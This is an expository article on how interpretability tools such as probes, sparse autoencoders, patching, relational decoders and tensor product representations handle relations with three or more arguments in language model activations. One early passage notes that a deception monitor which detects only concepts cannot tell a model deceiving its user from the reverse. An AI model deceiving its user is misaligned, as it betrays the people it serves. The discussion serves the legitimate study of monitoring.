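# Interpreting relations with three or more arguments in language model activations

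## Relations, roles and the reading of activations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of it. In the process it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what information these numbers carry. Single concepts have proved fairly easy to find. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which researchers located a component of a model's activations for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model fixated on the bridge.

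Relations are harder, because a relation includes the role each thing plays as well as the things themselves. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI safety, in which a monitor might scan a model's activations for signs of deception. The same four concepts (model, user, plan and deceive) occur whether the model is planning to deceive its user or the user is planning to deceive the model, so a monitor that detects only the concepts cannot distinguish the two cases.

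### Arguments, roles and fillers

The sentence "Ana sold the car to Ben for 900 euros" describes a relation, selling, that connects Ana, the car, Ben and a price. Each of these is an *argument* of the relation, and the number of arguments is the relation's *arity*. Selling for a price has arity four, so it is a four-place relation. Without the price, it is a three-place relation.

Mathematicians treat a relation as a set of ordered lists. "Sold" is then the set of all lists (seller, thing, buyer, price) that describe an actual sale, and "Ana sold Ben the car for 900 euros" means that (Ana, car, Ben, 900 euros) is in that set. The order matters because (Ben, car, Ana, 900 euros) describes a different sale, after which Ana owns the car.

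Ordinary language does not keep arguments in a fixed order. *Semantic Role Labeling*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2023), describes one purchase of stock by a company in five ways. The company is the subject of "bought" in one version, follows "to" in a version with "sold", and is attached to the noun "purchase" in another, but it is the buyer in all five. Buyer is its *role*, the part an argument plays in the relation. A *filler* is the particular item that occupies a role, so Ana fills the role of seller and Ben the role of buyer. Rewording the sale as "Ben bought the car from Ana for 900 euros" changes the verb, subject and word order, but each filler keeps its role.

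Linguists disagree about how general roles should be. Each kind of event can have its own roles (a breaking has a breaker, an opening has an opener), or many kinds can share broad ones such as *agent*, the one who brings an event about. PropBank, a collection of sentences with role labels, numbers the roles separately for each sense of each verb. Jurafsky and Martin report that nobody has found a standard set. This matters for interpreting a model because the fact that Ana is the seller could show up in the activations as a signal specific to sales, as a broader signal for whoever acts, or only as a mark that hers was the first name in the text. A researcher cannot distinguish these possibilities using only the sentence about the car.

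How much does a tool miss if it reports the items and not their roles? With three people the count is easy. "Ana recommended Ben to Carla" has a recommender, a person recommended and a recipient. Any of the three people can fill the first role, either of the other two can fill the next, and the last person takes what is left, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 assignments:

- Ana recommended Ben to Carla, or Carla to Ben.
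- Ben recommended Ana to Carla, or Carla to Ana.
- Carla recommended Ana to Ben, or Ben to Ana.

All six sentences use the same five words but describe six different events, so someone who knew only the words would have a one-in-six chance of picking the right event.

Four fillers can be assigned to four roles in 24 ways, but for the sale of the car only two of these make sense, the correct one and the one that swaps Ana and Ben, because cars do not sell people and prices do not buy anything. A model could therefore assign the car its correct role from plausibility alone, without using the grammar. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, guard against this with reversible sentences such as "the tiger punched the panther", where either animal could be the agent. They also use the passive version, "the panther was punched by the tiger",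 which changes the order of the nouns but not their roles. Without such pairs, a method that only finds the first noun would appear to find the agent.

*Binding* is whatever in the activations records which filler goes with which role, or which items belong together. The term comes from cognitive science, where the "binding problem" is the question of how a network, usually the brain, joins separate pieces of information. The definition includes which items belong together because role labels are not enough when a text describes more than one event. In "Ana sold the car to Ben, and Carla sold the bike to Dan", there are two sellers and two buyers, so even perfect role labels would not determine who sold the bike. Linking the items in pairs is not always enough either, because the pairs may not determine the whole relation.

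### Two meanings of "triple"

Many papers say they study "triples", but not all use the word in the same sense. One meaning comes from the way databases and the web store information. W3C's *RDF 1.1 Concepts and Abstract Syntax*, a standard for describing data on the web, breaks every statement into a subject, a predicate and an object. The predicate names a relation between two things, the subject and the object. *Defining N-ary Relations on the Semantic Web* (Noy and Rector, 2006) explicitly distinguishes the predicate, which shows which relation the pair belongs to, from the two individuals in the pair.

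A sale does not fit this format. In Noy and Rector's example, John buys a book from an online shop for 15 dollars as a birthday gift. To store the purchase, they add an item that stands for it and connect that item by two-place links to the buyer, the seller, the book, the amount and the purpose.

Interpretability researchers use the database meaning and have added another. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, use triples of an entity, a relation and an attribute, such as (table, manufactured in, Australia). Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, use triples of a character, an object and a state. These come from stories in which someone fills a container with a drink, and the model must say what a character believes the container holds. The arity is the number of items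 in the triple, not counting the relation's name.

| Statement | Name of the relation | Arguments | Arity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | chase | cats, dogs | 2 |
| (table, manufactured in, Australia) | manufactured in | table, Australia | 2 |
| Doris gave the book to Cary | give | Doris, book, Cary | 3 |
| Bob believes of the bottle that it holds beer | believe-of | Bob, bottle, beer | 3 |
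| Ana sold the car to Ben for 900 euros | sell | Ana, car, Ben, 900 euros | 4 |

Database-style triples are not trivial for a model to represent. One of Dai and colleagues' texts says that Sean hails from Phoenix and now resides in Perm, so a model that has linked Sean to both cities must also track which relation goes with which city. Experiments on such texts are therefore relevant to three-place relations, but they do not settle how models represent them, because the texts never require three participants to share one event.

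### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that Denning and colleagues use has 32 layers and uses a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token.

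A layer does not replace a token's vector. It computes something and adds the result to what is already there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{new}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

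The running total is called the *residual stream*, a vector that the transformer keeps for each token and updates at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, and that output stays there unless a later layer removes it.

The feed-forward step works on each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, through many small units per layer called *attention heads*. A head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it can draw on. It scores each of these tokens by taking the dot product of the query and that token's key (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The head turns the scores into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted sum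 of the values to the current token's stream. Queries and keys thus determine which tokens the head draws information from, and values determine what information it moves. A head working at "Ben" could put most of its weight on "Ana" and add information about her to Ben's vector.

The vector at a word therefore represents more than that word. Elhage and colleagues think that part of the residual stream at a token is often reserved for information about other tokens. This is useful for relations, because a model has to bring information about several participants together in one place to connect them.

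Token order also limits where a model that generates text can combine the arguments of a relation, because each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The vector for "Ana" at the start of the sentence is the same whether she goes on to sell the car, buy it or steal it. Any record that she is the seller must therefore be at a later token, and no vector before the price can hold all four arguments. For this reason, Denning and colleagues use the vector at the closing full stop to represent a whole sentence in such models.

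### Directions, probes and patches

A vector with thousands of entries is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and most methods for interpreting it rely on the geometry of that space. Researchers usually start by assuming that a concept corresponds to a direction and that a representation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts in it. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with two dimensions. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. They also point out that a sum does not depend on order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. The representation therefore needs some other way to mark who chases, and they propose the tensor product, which multiplies each filler's vector by a vector for its role.

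A direction can represent a role as well as a thing. Dawlah and colleagues compute a role direction as the difference between the average activation from sentences in which an entity is the agent and the average from sentences in which it receives the action.

When one direction is not enough, researchers look for a *subspace*, a small set of directions that they can study or edit separately from the rest. For example, Dai and colleagues fit a subspace of two to five dimensions in which the position of an attribute such as "Australia" depends on which entity and relation it goes with.

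A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the vector. It multiplies, adds up, adds a constant, and goes by the sign:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, and training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that, for example, sellers get positive scores and buyers negative ones. Dawlah and colleagues train such a probe to tell agents from patients (those whom the action affects). They test it each time on a pair of participants left out of the training data, so that it cannot succeed by memorising who tends to do what. If the probe does well on this test, a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations, but the result does not show whether the model uses it.

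*Activation patching*, which Prakash and colleagues call an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with one from another input to see how the output changes. Suppose a model is given "Ana sold the car to Ben. The car now belongs to" and continues with "Ben". A researcher then runs it on "Ben sold the car to Ana. The car now belongs to", saves the vector at one token in one layer, and repeats the first run with that vector inserted at the same token position and layer. If the model now continues with "Ana", the vector carried information that determines whom the model names as the owner.

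What it carried is still open. At the last token, just before the output, the patch may have moved the finished answer and no binding at all, so the choice of token and layer matters a great deal, and so does the choice of the second input. Researchers can also patch more finely, by exchanging only the part of the vector that lies in a chosen subspace:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + P(h_{\text{other}} - h)$$

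where $P$ keeps the component inside the subspace and discards everything else. Zhang and colleagues describe a blunter relative, *ablation*, which sets an activation to zero or to an average and measures what the model can no longer do.

Researchers have used the same tools to study facts that a model learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that stay fixed while it runs. Zhang and colleagues recount the best-known case, the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely, and then restored clean activations one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The prompt did not have to state the fact. Ana's sale, by contrast, appears in no training text, so the model must assemble the relation from the words in the prompt. The subject here is relations that a text describes as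 the model reads it, and stored facts come in only where a method depends on them.

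## What is lost when a relation is read as separate features or as pairs

Most methods for reading activations assume some form of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that an activation is a sum of concept vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it for an activation $h$ that encodes $n$ concepts:

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

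In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) weight each concept in the sum and explain how to recover those weights. If the concept vectors are nearly orthogonal and only a few concepts are present at once, the dot product of $h$ with a concept's vector is close to that concept's weight. This works even when there are more concepts than dimensions, though the estimates get noisier.

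### A sum has no order

If the concepts are the words, the sum of their vectors is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". A probe's output depends only on that sum, so any probe, however complex, would give both sentences the same label.

Language models respond differently to the two sentences, so their activations must contain more than a sum of word concepts. The extra information could be in the same vector, as further terms in the sum, or it could be spread over the vectors of several tokens, where inspecting one token at a time would miss it.

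To find out which concepts are in the sum, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each activation as a short list of features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give the computation:

$$f = \tau\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first equation turns the activation $x$ into a much longer vector $f$, in which the function $\tau$ sets most entries to zero. The second equation rebuilds the activation from the remaining entries. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active entries. Each entry has its own direction, a column of $W_d$, and researchers label the entry by looking at the texts that activate it. For "cats chase dogs", the result might be a list of three labels (cats, chase and dogs), each with a strength, and this list has no order either.

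Bolik and colleagues tested whether these lists of features behave as lists when adjectives are added to a noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active at the word "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", with some new ones for the colour. Large enough autoencoders behaved this way in a toy model with artificial activations, but not in real language models (mainly a small one, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters). Over 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, the active features changed in ways that did not match human judgements of how much the concept had changed. The vector at a noun therefore reflects the words around it, but the change appears as features switching on and off, and their labels may not explain why. The experiment covers only adjectives and does not show that a change of role has the same effect.

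### Features for a filler in its role

There is a simple way to save the sum. The concepts in it do not have to be words. Suppose the model has one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". The two sentences then have different sums:

$$h_1 = c_{\text{cats as subject}} + c_{\text{chase}} + c_{\text{dogs as object}}$$

$$h_2 = c_{\text{dogs as subject}} + c_{\text{chase}} + c_{\text{cats as object}}$$

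Features like these are *atomic*, because each filler-role combination has its own vector, not one built from separate vectors for the filler and the role. A sparse autoencoder could list them like any other feature.

If a model has a separate feature for each filler in each role, 10,000 possible fillers and three broad roles require 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 vectors, which is not absurd. If each verb has its own roles, as in PropBank, 5,000 verbs with three roles apiece require 150 million. And when a text describes one sale by Ana and another by Carla, role-filler features, like role labels, would not determine which of them sold the bike. One feature for each complete event would solve that, but 10,000 fillers allow 10,000³ possible triples, so a single verb would need a trillion features.

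McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to store each role-filler pair as an atomic feature, because they would have to learn such a large vocabulary. Zhang and McCoy object that atomic features do not capture how concepts are related. A feature for cats that chase would have no connection to a feature for cats that are chased. Zhang and McCoy's test sentences follow the template "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. For these sentences, a scheme with one vector per sentence needs 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 vectors, a scheme with atomic pairs needs 77 + 77 + 5 = 159, and a scheme that combines fillers with roles by a general rule needs 85, of which 82 are for fillers and three are for roles.

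Researchers who design databases have met the same problem. *Two-dimensional Taxonomy for n-ary Knowledge Representation Learning Methods* (Lu, Tupikina and Alam, 2025) surveys systems that learn vectors for facts with any number of arguments. An early system, m-CP, gives each entity a separate vector for every position it can occupy, so what it learns about an entity in one position does not carry over to another. Lu and colleagues report that this wastes parameters and generalises poorly when facts have different numbers of arguments. But a system that uses the same vector for Schwarzenegger in every role may accept that he played the character Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*. HypE, a later system than m-CP, keeps one vector per entity and transforms it according to position.

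Representing relations with atomic features takes a large number of features, but models may still have them, and some experiments have found features that look atomic. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters. The experiment used prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Giving is a three-place relation, with a giver, a gift and a recipient. For each of the 16 names in the experiment, Munigety found at least one feature that was strongly active when that person was the recipient (an average of 30 to 52) and hardly active when the same person was the giver (0 to 7).

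There are reasons to doubt that these features mean "Mary as recipient". Removing one of them did reduce the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 logits (a logit is the raw score for a possible next word) on prompts where the corresponding person was the recipient. But removing 15 at once lowered the average preference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name on 98 per cent of prompts. Munigety infers that the model has other ways to reach the answer. On names outside the training set, different features were active, and they were not specific to one person, since the same feature was the most active one for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate.

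The design also does not rule out a simpler explanation. Munigety took the activations at the last word of the prompt, where the model is always about to produce the recipient's name, so a feature for "the next word is Mary" would have passed the same test. Prompts that mention the recipient and then ask for the giver would distinguish the two explanations.

*AlignSAE* (2025) builds features for the relation instead of its participants. It adds one slot for each relation in the data to an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and training pushes the slot for the relation that a question is about to dominate at the end of the question. Everything else in the activation, including any information about who or what stands in that relation, goes to 10,000 or 100,000 unlabelled features.

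Even a clean feature for "actor as subject" would not show that the model stores the combination as a single unit. Zhang and McCoy built sparse autoencoders by calculation instead of training. They fitted filler vectors and role vectors to the activations of six models, then used these vectors to compute one feature for each role-filler pair. In 95 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, a feature was more active on sentences with its pair than on sentences without it. So features that look atomic in a catalogue can come from a representation that combines fillers and roles systematically.

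McCoy and colleagues have a test that distinguishes these two cases. They fit an equation that predicts a network's activations from fillers and roles, leaving certain combinations out of the fitting data, such as every sequence with the letter C in third place. They then test the equation on sequences that contain those combinations. If the network stores "C in third place" as an atom, the other data provide no information about its vector. One can then only assign the leftover letters to the leftover places at random, which succeeds one time in six when there are three unfamiliar combinations.

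The fitted equations did much better than this for nearly all the small networks trained on letter sequences, except a transformer that interleaved them, and also for language models' vectors at the full stop after lists and sentences. McCoy and colleagues checked the test on networks whose inner workings they knew, and it succeeded on those that combined fillers and roles systematically and failed on the others. This is better evidence against purely atomic storage than any count of features, although a model could still have some atomic features for very common combinations. The rule they propose combines fillers and roles by multiplying them.

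### Duplicate features and missing ones

A model can keep roles apart without multiplying anything. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme in which the model passes each item through a matrix that depends on its position, then adds:

$$r = Ax + By$$

Swapping $x$ and $y$ now changes the result, so "the duck on the capybara" and "the capybara on the duck" get different vectors. With a third matrix, the scheme can represent a third argument. They point out that the output of an attention layer has a similar form, since each head applies its own matrix to the information it moves.

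A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors, with $m$ concepts and two positions, will probably find $2m$ features, because $Av$ and $Bv$ point in different directions even though both come from the same concept vector $v$. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates *echo features*. Three positions would give three copies of each concept. Both copies of "duck" will be active on texts about ducks, so someone who labels features by looking at examples may call both "duck". The labels would then omit the role, which is the only difference between the two features.

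With multiplicative schemes the number of features grows faster, because every pair of concepts can produce its own feature, giving $m^2$ in all. Wattenberg and Viégas see signs of this in an early catalogue of features from a small language model. It has separate features for prepositions in scientific texts and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions. Many combinations will also be too rare to find. For example, an autoencoder may learn "inspiring" and "architecture" but not "inspiring architecture", because the combination is less common. Wattenberg and Viégas call features that the standard methods miss for this reason *dark matter*.

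Echo features could also mislead people who try to change a model's behaviour. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, a layer adds to each token some information about the previous one:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

If $v$ is the direction for toxic content, a token can carry $v$ (this word is toxic), $Av$ (the previous word was) or both. A probe trained on the last token of each prompt, usually a harmless function word, would learn $Av$ and might predict toxic output well. But subtracting $Av$ from the activations could have little effect if the model relies mostly on $v$ when choosing the next word. Several studies had already found that the best direction for predicting a behaviour differs from the best one for controlling it. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest echoes as one possible cause but call their argument speculative. It uses idealised vectors, and they did not test it on a trained model.

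### Decoders that map a subject to an object

A researcher can look for the link between two items instead of listing features. The best-known method for this comes from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. It deals with facts a model learned in training, such as the fact that Miles Davis plays the trumpet.

They take the vector $s$ at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and the vector $o$ in the last layer from which the model produces "trumpet". Between the two lies a complicated computation with many layers. Hernandez and colleagues approximate it with a matrix and a constant:

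$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

To get $W$, they compute the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of $o$ responds to a tiny change in each entry of $s$, and average it over eight examples of the relation. This underestimates the size of the changes, so they correct it with the factor $\beta$. Then they apply the same $W$ and $b$ to other musicians and check whether the predicted instrument matches the model's own answer.

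They tested this on 47 relations, mostly with GPT-J, a model from 2021. For 48 per cent of the relations, the decoder reproduced the model's answer for more than half of the subjects. They could also use the decoder in reverse to work out how to alter the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". For other relations, such as a company and its chief executive, the decoder did poorly even on facts the model itself got right.

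Later work makes it doubtful that these decoders represent relations at all. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each decoder to the subjects of every other relation and found that the decoders extract broad properties. For example, the decoder that maps a capital city to its country and the one that maps a dish to its country both extract something like "country of X", whatever X is. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear maps by another method and found that how well they work depends on the model, the layer and the wording of the relation.

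Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, confirmed that decoders for OLMo-3-7B vary widely in success. The one for a country's capital agrees with the model 87.5 per cent of the time, and the one for a person's father 7.5 per cent. They then built a readout from the neutral prompt "… is known for", which mentions no relation, and checked how highly it ranks the answer the model gives when asked about the capital or the father. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with the decoders' success at 0.74. This suggests that a decoder works well mainly when the subject's vector already makes the answer prominent.

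Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look, because the test compares only the first token of the answer. For 54 of the 91 people in the university data, the model's first token was "University".

A relation with three arguments poses a more basic difficulty, because the decoder maps one vector to one vector and has no input for a third argument. If Ana sold the car to Ben and the bike to Carla, a decoder from sellers to buyers has to return a single result for Ana. A researcher could fit more decoders, one from seller to thing sold and another from thing sold to buyer, but it remains to be shown whether even a complete set of pairs would capture the sale.

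### Two sets of sales with the same pairs

In general it would not. In both sets of sales below, the sellers are Ana and Ben, the buyers are Cy and Di, and the goods are cars and boats.

| Sales A | Sales B |
|---|---|
| Ana sold Cy a car | Ana sold Cy a boat |
| Ana sold Di a boat | Ana sold Di a car |
| Ben sold Cy a boat | Ben sold Cy a car |
| Ben sold Di a car | Ben sold Di a boat |

No sale in A occurs in B. Now break each set into pairs:

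- *Seller and buyer.* Ana–Cy, Ana–Di, Ben–Cy and Ben–Di, once each in A and once each in B.
- *Seller and good.* Ana–car, Ana–boat, Ben–car and Ben–boat, again once each in both.
- *Buyer and good.* Cy–car, Cy–boat, Di–car and Di–boat, once each in both.

A and B yield the same twelve pairs, with the same counts. A method that uses only the pairs therefore cannot distinguish A from B, so it cannot determine whether Ana sold Cy a car or a boat.

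We can see why this happens by writing 0 for Ana, Cy and car, and 1 for Ben, Di and boat. Every sale in A then has an even number of ones, and every sale in B an odd number. Whether that number is even or odd depends on all three digits, so two digits are not enough to determine it. The same construction works for longer relations. With four digits, the even and odd sets contain the same combinations of digits in any three positions, so a four-place relation cannot always be recovered from its three-place parts.

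Pairs can also suggest a sale that never took place. Suppose a text contains only the first three sales in B: Ana sold Cy a boat, Ana sold Di a car, and Ben sold Cy a car. Ana sold something to Cy, Ana sold a car, and Cy bought a car, so someone who reads only the pairs could conclude that Ana sold Cy a car. Counting how often each pair occurs would expose this error, but it would not distinguish A from B.

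Pairs are enough when a text describes only one or two sales. With one sale, even a list of role-filler features determines who did what. With two, the role-filler list can fail, as it did for Ana's car and Carla's bike, but the pairs still work. A false sale would have to combine two participants from one real sale with a third who appears only in the other. The third participant's pairs with the first two would then both have to come from that other sale, so all three participants would belong to it and the sale would be real. Pairs can fail once there are three sales with overlapping participants. An experiment whose texts describe one or two events can therefore succeed completely without showing that the model represents a three-place relation as a whole.

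The sales also show why adding a second input to a linear decoder is not enough. Suppose a decoder predicts the buyer from the seller's vector $s$ and the good's vector $g$ by giving each its own matrix:

$$o \approx W_1 s + W_2 g + b$$

Its preference for Cy over Di is then a number that depends on the seller, plus a number that depends on the good, plus a constant: $p(\text{seller}) + q(\text{good}) + k$. For sales A, this must be positive for Ana and the car and for Ben and the boat, where Cy is the buyer. It must be negative for Ana and the boat and for Ben and the car, where the buyer is Di. But the two positive cases add up to

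$$p(\text{Ana}) + p(\text{Ben}) + q(\text{car}) + q(\text{boat}) + 2k$$

and so do the two negative ones. A number cannot be both positive and negative, so no choice of matrices works.

The proof assumes that Ana's vector is the same in both of her sales, and likewise for the others. This need not hold inside a transformer, because attention can add information about a sale to the vectors of its participants. A transformer also has non-linear steps, so the limit established by the proof applies only to the decoder.

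### An index for each event

The information missing from the pairs is which of them belong to the same sale. One solution is to give every sale a label and to link each participant to the label instead of to the other participants. For sales A:

| Event index | Seller | Buyer | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| sale 1 | Ana | Cy | car |
| sale 2 | Ana | Di | boat |
| sale 3 | Ben | Cy | boat |
| sale 4 | Ben | Di | car |

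The label is an *event index*, and every entry in the table is a two-place statement, such as "the seller in sale 1 is Ana". There are twelve of these statements, as many as there were pairs, but unlike the pairs they determine who sold what to whom. To find out what Ana sold Cy, a reader can find a label with Ana as seller and Cy as buyer, then look up the good under the same label, which in sales A is a car. Sales B would give a different table, however the sales were numbered.

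Noy and Rector use the same solution when they add an extra item for each purchase. Lu and colleagues call it reification and list it with methods that link the participants directly to one another. They say that such conversions into two-place facts often lose higher-order structure, make the data sparser and require too many parameters. But the sales example shows that the loss of structure comes from linking participants directly. An event index preserves the whole relation if the labels and roles are complete, but it requires an extra item for every event.

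Linguists and philosophers reached the idea from grammar. Donald Davidson argued in *The Logical Form of Action Sentences* (1967) that a sentence about an action also refers to an event, although no word in it names one. His best-known example is "Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom with a knife at midnight". If this sentence expressed a five-place relation between Jones, the toast, a room, a tool and a time, that relation would differ from the two-place one in "Jones buttered the toast", and it would be unclear why the long sentence implies the short one. Davidson instead analysed the long sentence as stating that there was an event, that it was a buttering of the toast by Jones, that it was in the bathroom, and so on. Dropping some of these clauses gives the short sentence. Davidson kept Jones and the toast together in one clause with the event, but later linguists gave each role its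 own clause, which produces the table above.

### Whether three places reduce to two

The event index raises the question of whether a three-place relation has been reduced to two-place ones. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce maintained in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries that some three-place relations are irreducible, and his standard example was giving. If Ana puts down a book and Ben later picks it up, both facts are two-place, and together they do not amount to a gift. Giving makes Ben the owner, which involves Ana, Ben and the book at once.

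Peirce pictured a relation as having one loose end for each argument, and his rule for combining relations was to join two loose ends at a time. Under this rule, two-place relations form only chains and loops, and a chain has two loose ends however long it is. Two three-place relations joined at one point have 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 loose ends, which makes a four-place relation. Peirce concluded that relations with more than three places can be built from three-place ones, but that three-place ones cannot be built from anything simpler.

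The logician Willard Van Orman Quine reached a seemingly opposite result. *Reduction to a Dyadic Predicate* (1954) shows how to translate a theory with predicates of any arity into one with a single two-place predicate, by introducing additional objects that stand for combinations of the original ones. A familiar device of this kind treats the triple (Ana, car, Ben) as a pair whose first member is the pair (Ana, car).

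Quine and Peirce are both right, because they count different things as a reduction. Quine allows new objects, while Peirce does not allow more than two ends to meet at a point. The event index adds a new object, "sale 1", where three links meet. Quine would count this as a complete reduction, but for Peirce the meeting of the three links is itself a three-place relation, so the table has only moved the relation there.

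For a language model, an experiment can settle the disagreement. A model that keeps only pairwise links between words cannot distinguish sales A from sales B. A model that does distinguish them must either represent whole triples or have some equivalent of the extra object, such as a signal shared by Ana, Cy and the car but absent from the participants in other sales. Researchers have found similar signals, though mostly for items linked in pairs.

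Feature-based tools could easily miss indices that mark which participants belong to the same event. Wattenberg and Viégas explain that an index only has to match among the participants of one event and differ between events, so the model could use practically random vectors, with different ones in each text. A sparse autoencoder finds directions that recur across many texts, and a probe needs a label that means the same thing in all of them. A random index provides neither, so a researcher has to compare tokens with one another to find it. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training sparse autoencoders on the differences between token vectors, which might yield features for relations.

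Ordinary sparse autoencoders do capture some signals related to binding, but in dense features, which are active on a large share of all tokens. These features are hard to label, and researchers had worried that they were by-products of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace that dense features occupy, trained new autoencoders on what was left, and found that few new dense features appeared. Dense features therefore seem to reflect something in the residual stream itself. One class of them is tied to binding items in context, so researchers who discard dense features as noise may lose information about which items belong together.

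## Tensor products of roles and fillers

Smolensky introduced the rule that McCoy and colleagues propose, multiplying each filler by its role, in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) and presented it in full in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He wanted to show how a neural network could store variables and their values in patterns of activity. In a sale, the variables are the roles (seller, buyer) and the values are the fillers (Ana, Ben).

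### Multiplying and recovering

Give every filler a vector $f$ and every role a vector $r$. To bind a filler to a role, multiply each entry of $f$ by each entry of $r$ and arrange the products in a table, with one row per entry of $f$ and one column per entry of $r$. This table is the *outer product*, which for two vectors is the same thing as their tensor product. A *tensor product representation* of a whole event is the sum of these tables:

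$$M = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top$$

Take fillers with two entries, Ana = (2, 1), Ben = (1, 3) and car = (5, 2), and roles with three, seller = (1, 0, 0), buyer = (1, 1, 0) and thing sold = (0, 0, 1). "Ana sold the car to Ben" then becomes:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Ana as seller}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\3&3&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Ben as buyer}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0&5\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{car as thing sold}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&5\\4&3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

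If Ben sells the car to Ana instead, the total has rows (3, 2, 5) and (4, 1, 2), so the two sales get different encodings.

Getting a filler back out is called *unbinding*. To find the seller, we need a vector whose dot product with the seller role is 1 and whose dot product with each of the other roles is 0. Here (1, −1, 0) does the job. Taking its dot product with each row of the total gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which is (2, 1), or Ana. The matching vector for the buyer is (0, 1, 0), which gives (1, 3), or Ben, and the one for the thing sold is (0, 0, 1), which gives the car. These are the *dual vectors* of the roles. Writing $u_j$ for the dual of role $j$:

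$$M u_j = \sum_i f_i\,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j$$

Every term in the sum vanishes except the one for role $j$.

Multiplying the total by the role vector seller = (1, 0, 0) instead of its dual gives (3, 4), which is Ana plus Ben, because the seller and buyer roles overlap. A role vector is its own dual only if it has length one and is perpendicular to all the other roles.

Dual vectors exist for all the roles exactly when the roles are *linearly independent*, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the role of thing sold were (2, 1, 0), the sum of seller and buyer. Any vector that gives 0 with seller and 0 with buyer then also gives 0 with thing sold, so nothing can single out the thing sold. A cleverer way of reading the matrix would not help, because the information is gone. The car as thing sold has the same encoding as the car acting as seller and buyer at once:

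$$\text{car} \otimes (r_{\text{seller}} + r_{\text{buyer}}) = \text{car} \otimes r_{\text{seller}} + \text{car} \otimes r_{\text{buyer}}$$

Exact recovery therefore needs role vectors with at least as many entries as there are roles. The fillers do not have to be linearly independent. The example used three fillers in two dimensions, and they only had to differ from one another.

When there are more roles than dimensions, unbinding returns the right filler plus some of the others. This error can be tolerable if the overlaps between role vectors are small. Smolensky says the representation "saturates gracefully" as the structures get larger.

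### Adding a second sale

Now let the text continue, "and Carla sold the bike to Dan". Adding the second sale to the first gives:

$$M = (\text{Ana}+\text{Carla})\otimes r_{\text{seller}} + (\text{Ben}+\text{Dan})\otimes r_{\text{buyer}} + (\text{car}+\text{bike})\otimes r_{\text{thing}}$$

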